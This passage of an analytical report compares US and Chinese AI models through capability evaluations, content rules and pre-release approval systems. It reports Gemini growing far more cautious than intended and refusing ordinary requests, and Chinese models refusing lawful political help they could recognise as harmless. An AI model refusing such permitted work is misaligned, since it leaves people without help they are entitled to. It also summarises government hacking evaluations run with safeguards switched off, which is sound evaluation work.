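4. It works out how much earlier American models had reached the Chinese model's level.

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14), but this does not mean it solves 14 times as many tasks. If DeepSeek's model solves a task 10% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 solves it 61% of the time. GPT-5.5's predicted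 success rate is 93% on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and 99% on one it solves 90% of the time.

Scores on whole tests look closer than this because most tests include some tasks that both models can do easily and some that neither can do.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
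| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

The two countries look nearly level on the last four rows alone, and DeepSeek's model beats Claude Opus 4.6 on two of them. The first two rows are held-out tests, whose questions are not public. A developer can train a model on the questions of a public test, deliberately or by accident, which inflates the model's score. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, but a few outside organisations may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

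The large gaps on held-out tests suggest that public tests overstate the ability of DeepSeek's model. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the hacking challenges are public and also show a large gap. Several of the tests with small gaps are also too easy to separate the best models. When the leading model scores 100% in mathematics, the test can't measure how much further ahead it might be.

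The gap is 460 points on CAISI's scale and 39 on Arena's. On both scales, 400 points represent a tenfold change in odds, but Arena's scale uses the odds of winning a vote and CAISI's uses the odds of completing a task. American models gained roughly 460 points on CAISI's scale in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, compared with about 7.5 a month on Arena. At those rates, the gap is about eight months on CAISI's scale and about five on Arena's. The two gaps also involve different Chinese models, so they contradict each other much less than the phrases "effectively closed" and "14 times the odds" suggest.

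Two months later the lag was shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Timing explains part of this change. A country's lag is shortest on the day one of its companies releases a strong model, and it grows every time a rival improves until the next release. A single evaluation measures the lag at one point in that cycle, so an average over several years is more reliable.

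### Epoch AI's average and the case of Kimi K3

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier had been American. The data for that average run to December 2025. Epoch's index resembles CAISI's scale, but it uses scores on whole benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as models improve.

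DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index. That was slightly below the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3, an American model released almost eight months earlier, in April. However, the margins of error of the two scores overlap, and a small change in either score could change the estimated lag by months.

The choice of index matters as much as those margins. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways in July 2026, using either Epoch's index or the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

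| Method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, against the American models with the nearest scores | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis, comparing the two countries' trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch's index, against the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch's index, comparing trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Epoch's index, time for China's trend to reach the best American model | 11 months |

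The indexes differ partly because Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, and K3 is strong in both. The commentator scaling01 therefore considers that index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. The lower three rows are less certain than they look, because they depend on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated before Epoch had finished its tests.

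The last row measures a different kind of gap from the others. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. The two would be equal if both countries progressed steadily at the same speed. But in April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, which was far more capable than K3. The backward-looking gap doesn't reflect the size of that jump. The forward-looking gap does, but it is a forecast, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. For a government worried about one dangerous capability, the forward-looking gap is more useful because it estimates how long it will be before a rival has that capability too.

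### Who chooses the tests

Developers choose which results to publish, and their choices tend to make the gap look smaller. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models two months older, but on CAISI's tests the difference was eight months. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months, longer than the tests it reported would imply. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

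Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tests concerned vision or agents, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry. The list also included no really difficult mathematics. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, when Epoch tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

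CAISI has an interest in the answer as well. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". An agency that answers to him might be tempted to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI's methods offer some protection against this. It committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, published the scores on which DeepSeek's model beat an American one, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science test to check that it was running the model properly.

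Small details of a test can change the score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests unless CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for such tests. A careless or hostile tester could make a model look months older by leaving out such a prompt.

The best reason to trust CAISI's broad picture is that organisations outside the American government get similar results. Epoch's average of seven months is close to CAISI's six to eight. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares leading open-weight models with closed ones at hacking. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that these figures come from 70 tests of narrow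 skills, and that the gap was somewhat longer on attacks with many steps.

Kimi K3's results show how much wider the gap can be on the hardest tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to build a working attack from each. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious kind of attack lets the intruder run any program on the victim's machine. The American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 for none.

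The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven. The testers called these results preliminary. They had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which customers can't do, so the results compare what the models are capable of, not what the public can get from them.

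The right tests for measuring the gap depend on why someone cares about it, so no set of tests is neutral. Arena, where the gap is small, is relevant to a company selling chatbots. The hacking results are more relevant to an army or a spy agency, and they showed a wide gap in July 2026.

### The figures from autumn 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the US and China at 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the figure had fallen to about 3% by October, following DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash. Neither article explains what these are percentages of. If they are shares of a benchmark score, a difference of a few points on an easy test can hide a large difference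 in ability, as with the close scores in CAISI's table. The trend is more informative than the level if Bloomberg calculated every figure the same way.

China Daily, a state newspaper, also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, was more cautious in the same article. He thought Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools, which is roughly what CAISI found.

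Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. In early December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put its score on the same index at 46 or 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. New American releases could explain a wider gap, but they could not lower K3.1 Pro's own score. Artificial Analysis may have switched to harder tests in the meantime. If so, the October and December gaps are on different scales, and comparing them would repeat the mistake people made with the 2.7%.

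EconoTimes also reported that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of an American model within 93 days on another measure, the Progress Index. EconoTimes didn't name the American model, so the figure may not show how far K3.1 Pro is behind the best one.

At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind. He cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). This prediction is compatible with a lag of three to six months at the time he wrote.

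The best estimates for 2026 put China about four to eight months behind the United States on broad tests of ability, and the gap probably narrowed between spring and summer. Sacks's June estimate of six to nine months was reasonable, though slightly high after Kimi K3 appeared.

### What release dates leave out

All these lags are measured between public release dates, but companies often have a model for some time before they release it. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities. scaling01 also suspects that more thorough safety testing might add a month to the real American lead.

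This makes it harder to use lags to judge the effect of values constraints. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and spends two months testing it for safety. The measured lead will be two months shorter than if the company had released the model at once, although its researchers could use the model all along. If a Chinese company waits for permission to release a finished model, China will likewise look further behind than its laboratories are. Release delays matter to customers and to anyone who cares about diffusion, but they matter much less to the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner described, in which a company uses its own best AI to build the next one.

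The measurements are also too coarse to show the effect of most individual rules. Reasonable methods gave estimates of Kimi K3's lag that differed by several months. If a rule delayed American models by two or three weeks, nobody could detect the delay by watching the national gap.

### India

CAISI and Epoch compare the United States with China, and neither gives a lag for India. Stanford HAI's chart of leading companies on Arena includes one from France, Mistral, but none from India. Indian developers train their own models, but no one has used these scales to measure how many months India is behind the frontier.

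Rankings of India usually rely on another Stanford product, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, whose 2025 edition placed India third in the world, behind the United States and China. The tool combines dozens of indicators of a country's AI activity, including research papers, patents, private investment, skilled workers, laws, computing infrastructure and public opinion. It puts the indicators on a common scale and adds them up using weights that users can change.

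A country can therefore have a high total without having good models. In an invented example with two indicators, country A scores 90 for its models and 10 for its workforce, while country B scores 30 and 80. With equal weights, B leads by 55 to 50 although its models are much worse. If models count for 70% of the total, A leads by 66 to 45. India's many software engineers and large research community rightly raise its score on an index of this kind. They may well help India spread AI through its economy, which is closer to the government's stated aim than building a frontier model.

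India's third place in vibrancy does not mean that it has the third-best models, and the ranking can't be converted into a lag in months. No measured lag supports claims that inclusion or data protection policies have caused India to fall further behind at the frontier or helped it catch up.

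## Rules on what a model may say

To find out whether content rules hold back AI development, researchers have to study individual models and the companies that make them, because the gap between countries is too coarse a measure. They have more evidence about these rules than about most values constraints, since anyone can ask an American and a Chinese model the same question and compare the answers. It is much harder to tell whether the rules that stop a model from discussing Tiananmen Square also make it worse at mathematics.

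### How a rule gets into a model

Developers can apply a content rule before, during or after training, and the drawbacks depend heavily on when they do it. The earliest opportunity is when they choose the training data. A developer can filter out certain documents so that the model never learns from them, but a crude filter also removes harmless documents that share words with the banned ones. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix, because the developer can't restore the missing knowledge without more training. In China, the state has already done some of the filtering. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) points out that after decades of internet censorship, developers can collect very little Chinese text about protests.

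The next stage is post-training. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how companies hire workers to score a model's answers. The developer then adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well, so it can apply a content rule by instructing the scorers. Writing the rule, collecting examples and checking the results all take staff time. The model may also apply the rule too broadly and refuse harmless requests, or it may get worse at something unrelated. Researchers call any such loss of capability, or extra cost, an alignment tax.

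System instructions take much less effort. They are text that a company adds to the start of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and can rewrite in an afternoon. Output filters are separate programs that check an answer and block it if it breaks the rules. A filter slows the service slightly and blocks some harmless answers, but it doesn't change the model's abilities, and the company's own researchers can use the model without it.

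How widely a rule applies also depends on where it is implemented. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, note that a rule trained into a model's weights is copied along with them, while a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service. If content rules slow frontier research, they most likely do so through data filtering and post-training, since instructions and server filters mainly affect customers.

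### Google's images of people

The best-known American example of a content rule going wrong is one that Google imposed on itself. In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images, including images of people. Its engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because Google has users all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But Gemini also varied the race of historical figures, and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that it often played down or ignored white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024).

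Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people on Thursday 22 February, about three weeks after the launch. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, described two faults in the model in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The engineers had not allowed for requests for which showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and the model had become far more cautious than they intended, so it refused some ordinary requests.

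Google suspended only Gemini's generation of images of people. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google Search and from the company's underlying AI models. On 28 August 2024 Google announced that it would restore the feature, starting with paying customers, so the suspension lasted a little over six months.

This is a fair example for people who think values reduce capability, since the rule made a product less accurate and the repair took half a year. But the delay affected only one feature of one app. Imagen 2, the underlying image model, could presumably have drawn a white Viking all along, and nothing in Google's account suggests that its researchers stopped work on the next language model. The rule was also partly commercial, because Google wanted a product that would suit customers everywhere. A company with no social aims might have tried something similar, with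 equally poor results.

### The order against "woke" AI

Trump gave a very similar example, of a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings, in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He signed this executive order on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only those large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) whose developers follow two principles:

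- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order is itself a values constraint, but its defenders argue that it is a customer's specification, and that a developer who dislikes it can sell to somebody else. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to each other, but that it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Companies can also meet the neutrality principle without changing the model, by disclosing their system instructions or other documents.

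The US order's condition on government contracts is much weaker than China's legal condition on serving the public. But most developers sell roughly the same model to everyone, so a large customer's demands can easily affect what the others get. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes the order as part of a campaign to move products towards conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality", and objects to its very broad definition of ideological bias, which includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. Two researchers interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) doubted that the complaint behind the order was really about ideology. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, said that most of the "woke" answers conservatives cited were refusals to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims. Chinasa Okolo of Brookings said that some people regard basic scientific facts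 as left-leaning.

The burden so far has been mostly paperwork. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order on 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask each vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Large developers usually have such documents already. Agencies may also ask for system instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government, which would cover Chinese censorship, among other information. OMB's guidance exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply it to them, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends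 it.

Firms that build services on other companies' models have more trouble. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, objected to a contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. It pointed out that most contractors don't own or run the models they use and so can't guarantee that those models are neutral. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

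The GSA then relaxed much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, it can charge the contractor for removing the model, up to 25% of the order's value.

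In contrast, the Pentagon issued a memo on 20 October, one day after that clause took effect, that made compliance with the original principles mandatory and supplied standard wording for contracts, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Fifteen months after Trump signed the order, two of the government's largest buyers were applying noticeably different versions of it. Hickok (2026) had already criticised the December guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts weakly. A rule that leaves so much to the vendor is unlikely to have slowed anyone down much, but it may not have changed the models much either.

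### Whether American models changed

The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026, almost a year after the order. It asked each model roughly thirty political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and limited the answers to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both sides in 93% of its answers. Two of the six models, Grok 4.3 and Gab's Arya, also leaned left, although their companies advertise them as alternatives to "woke" AI. They gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% and 50% of their answers, respectively.

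The Decoder concluded that Trump's campaign had not yet changed the pattern. The test can't quite establish that, because the Post did not run it on the same companies' models before the order. The 30-word limit probably also exaggerated the slant. Anthropic objected that its model normally has more room for context, and OpenAI and Google told Schaul they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

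The result also depends on where the political centre is. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a much larger test before Sweden's election that autumn. The researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues and compared the positions in the resulting texts, about 148,000 in all, with those of the Swedish parties. Most of the models were near the middle, and GPT, the most one-sided in the American test, mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts. Longer answers may explain part of the difference. The Swedish centre is also well to the left of the American one on matters such as public health care, so a model that a Swedish official considers neutral could seem biased to an American official.

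Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reported that OpenAI found about 30% less political bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, on a test of roughly 500 questions. OpenAI designed the test and graded its own models with it. It also released the first GPT-5 models only two weeks after Trump signed the order, so most of the work on them must have come before it.

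None of these tests measured capability. Grok's case suggests that changing a model's values may be harder than either side expects. Musk has wanted a less "woke" chatbot for years, but according to The Decoder, Grok probably learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their answers. Grok took a purely right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's own and suggests that somebody adjusted that topic by hand.

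### "Core socialist values"

Chinese developers work under a much stricter rule. Article 4 of the government's 2023 measures on generative AI requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu describe how the state enforces this. Companies must check that their training data is lawful, screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent more of it. Any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release, which can delay the product. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration.

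The regulator also audits models, mainly checking for a high rate of "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved the filters that block political and pornographic content. The rules therefore affect training data and filters as well as post-training.

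Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each one in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The Chinese models also gave more false or empty answers. Between 8% and 22% of their responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some responses denied the question's premise. Others left out the main point, such as one that described internet censorship as management "in accordance with the law". One identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The ranges overlap, so the best Chinese models were about as accurate as some American ones.

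Pan and Xu checked whether weaker technology or different customers could explain the refusals by testing the models on 30 less sensitive topics that people in China can discuss fairly freely. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one tested in a version from before the measures took effect on 15 August 2023. That is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, although ChatGLM came from a university and might have been more open for that reason. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't prove a cause.

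Liu and colleagues ran a cleverer test. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, in sets of three that were identical except for the place. In one version the activity happened in China, in another it happened in a foreign democracy, and in the third the towns were invented. These are the shares of requests that the models refused in English:

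| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the top row, because the requests are the same. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. American models also refused more when the request concerned China, for reasons that are unclear, but the pattern is much stronger in models from Chinese developers.

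The refusals resemble censorship on Chinese social media, where political scientists have found that censors worry more about people organising than complaining. The Chinese models refused 33% of requests to express an opinion and 60% of requests to mobilise others. Even when the request was to organise people in support of the government, they refused 54% of the time.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often evaded the question instead of refusing outright. Evasive answers made up 23% of the total in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only refusals therefore underestimates how much the models withhold from Chinese users.

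They did not find a clear difference between the two countries when they also tested requests for help with harmful projects, such as rigging an election. The Chinese models seemed to single out political requests more than the American ones did, by 18 percentage points, but with only eight models this could easily have been chance (p = 0.243), and the difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. American models also refuse many of these harmful requests. Pan and Xu's findings concern plain questions about Chinese politics, which American developers have no reason to block, so the two studies don't really conflict. An earlier study, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), likewise found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about other countries' politicians.

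Censorship on this scale makes a model less useful to some people. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao. The loss would be far greater for a student of modern history or a foreign newspaper. But it is limited to a narrow area, and a model that refuses to discuss politics can still write excellent software.

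### Whether the rules make a model less capable

A model may refuse requests it is able to understand, and Liu and colleagues tested for this. The Chinese models had refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government, without organising anybody. To check whether the models could tell criticism from mobilisation, the researchers showed them the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify each one. Three of the four models did this without refusing, and they correctly classified political criticism as harmless, in the sense of not organising anybody, 95% of the time. These models could make the distinction, but something in the training or the filters kept them from acting on it.

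One possible reason for refusing so broadly is that a company risks punishment for a forbidden answer but rarely for an unnecessary refusal. If so, some of the unnecessary refusals result from how the state enforces the rule rather than from the rule itself.

Training of this kind can damage unrelated skills, a loss known as the alignment tax. When OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to follow instructions in 2022, the model got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The engineers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training back in, and people strongly preferred the new model's answers. In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues studied newer models that reason step by step before answering, and found that training them to refuse harmful requests made them safer but worse at reasoning. Both results concern instruction-following and safety, not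 political censorship. The size of the loss depended on the method, and a careful developer can avoid much of it.

For censorship itself, the most direct evidence comes from removing it. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and the American search company Perplexity trained a copy further so that it would answer the questions R1 avoided. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a check on more than a thousand sensitive examples in several languages, in which human annotators and other models judged how often the new version evaded the question or gave a sanitised answer. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning ability had survived the change. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* likewise described the result as a wider range of topics without a decline in overall performance. It compared the two versions on four tests:

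- **MMLU**, multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects
- **DROP**, reading comprehension that often requires some arithmetic
- **MATH-500**, 500 competition problems in mathematics
- **AIME 2024**, 30 harder problems from an American school competition

If censorship had been suppressing R1's general ability, one might have expected the uncensored version to do better, but it did not visibly do so. This is useful evidence against a large alignment tax from the refusals that Perplexity removed, but the tests could have missed a small one. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, which left little room for improvement, and 79.8% on AIME 2024, where a single question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Perplexity's extra training might also have done some damage and so hidden a small gain. Because Perplexity was promoting a product, it had a strong incentive to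 report that the model was as capable as before.

A more basic problem is that Perplexity could only undo what DeepSeek had done late in training. Both versions learned from the same data, so if DeepSeek had filtered out useful documents, both would lack them and would still get equal scores. Extra training can teach a model the facts about a few hundred forbidden subjects, but it can't restore everything else that a broad filter may have removed. A clean comparison would require training the same model twice from the beginning, once with the filters and once without, and no company has much reason to use that much compute on the question.

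The comparison also leaves out the time spent on compliance. DeepSeek's staff had already spent whatever time the rules required when Perplexity downloaded R1, and the test scores don't show how many more experiments they might have run otherwise. Chinese laboratories don't usually publish how many people do this work, but a rough calculation is possible. If a laboratory of 200 people keeps 5 of them permanently on content rules, and its progress depends only on staff, it loses 2.5% of its effort, or 0.6 months of progress over two years. With 20 people the loss is 2.4 months, a substantial part of a lag of four to eight months. The true loss is probably smaller than either figure if chips are scarcer than engineers, because moving people to research doesn't give them more chips for experiments.

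## Testing and approval before release

Content rules mainly take up developers' staff time. A rule that requires testing or permission before release can also delay the release, because a company may have to hold back a finished model until somebody has checked it. Approval rules are therefore among the constraints most likely to cause a delay that outsiders can measure, and companies and regulators sometimes publish the dates.

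### How a check costs or saves time

Testing or review delays a release only when everything else is ready. A company loses no time if it tests a model's hacking ability while another team is still building the app. If it sends a finished model to a regulator and waits for an answer, the review delays the release by its full length. Engineers who write documents for the regulator also have less time for research. Uncertainty about the rules can set a company back more than the review or the paperwork, because a company that doesn't know what the regulator will ask for can't prepare for it, and may postpone the product or never build it.

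A check can also save time. A published procedure reduces the uncertainty, and a hospital or bank may buy a product sooner if an outsider has tested it, which speeds up diffusion even when the release itself comes later. Testing may also catch a fault that would have taken much longer to repair after release. The average effect is then:

net delay = length of the check − (chance that it prevents a failure × time the failure would cost)

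Google's customers waited about six months (26 weeks) for Gemini to generate images of people again. A four-week test of that feature would have saved time on average if it had more than about a 15% chance (4 ÷ 26) of preventing the failure that caused the delay.

### China's filing system

The 2023 measures that restrict what Chinese models may say also control which generative AI services, meaning those that produce text, images or other content, may open to the public. A company goes through these steps:

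1. It works out whether the rules apply. They cover services for the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that only does research, or uses a model internally, is exempt. Only services that could influence public opinion have to file.
2. It tests the model itself. A national technical standard from February 2024 calls for a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. In sample tests, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.
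3. It sends the results and supporting documents to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which may run its own tests before passing the application to the national office.
4. The national office adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch it.

An app that just calls a model already on the list needs only a simpler local registration. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the regulator may take down unfiled services, especially large ones, and app stores must check that a service has complied before listing it. AI companions that imitate people need a further security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users.

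The best-known delay involved ERNIE Bot, a chatbot made by the search company Baidu. Abiri, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, writes that Baidu waited roughly six months for the chatbot's security assessment and that Chinese media blamed the new rules. But he also writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the process "within weeks" once the documents were standardised.

Baidu presented ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later. China's rules for generative AI had taken effect only 16 days before the public release. The government was still writing them for most of the spring and summer, so much of the delay probably came from uncertainty about the procedure, and a company applying a year later would not have faced the same wait.

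However, Abiri's evidence for "within weeks" is thin. His sources report that eleven companies had approval by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect. That suggests quick decisions, although some of those companies may have started the process earlier. His other sources only count approvals, not how long companies waited for them. A regulator could approve 40 companies a month and still keep each new applicant waiting six months if 240 were already in the queue.

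The number of approvals has grown. Cui (2025) gives the regulator's totals up to the end of 2024, China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gives the next total, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers the rest of 2025. The last row adds the 48 services that Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists for January and February 2026 and the 72 that Digital Policy Alert lists for March and April.

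| End of period | Services filed in total |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| April 2026 | 868 |

The regulator approved about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 30 a month in early 2026. Its lists give the date of each approval but not of the application, so they don't show current waiting times. Most of these services are far from the frontier. The totals show that the system has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing AI products, but not whether it delays DeepSeek or Moonshot by two weeks or three months.

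If every leading Chinese model waited as long for approval as ERNIE Bot did, the wait would account for most of the measured lag of four to eight months. Waits that long seem unlikely in 2026, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and an improved version in October. The short gap between those releases doesn't rule out long waits, though, since a company can prepare one model while another awaits approval. Its researchers can also use a model before it is approved.

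### American rules and the dispute over state laws

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations to report the training to the government, explain how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Nobody knew of a published model that had used that much compute when Biden signed the order. The order became a symbol of overregulation, although it did not require anyone to get permission.

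Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. A week later Sacks wrote, in a post that Abiri quotes, that it had "hamstrung American AI companies" without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." Sacks was wrong about China, which by then had required security assessments for 17 months. The order can hardly have caused much delay, since it required only reports, from developers of models larger than any yet published.

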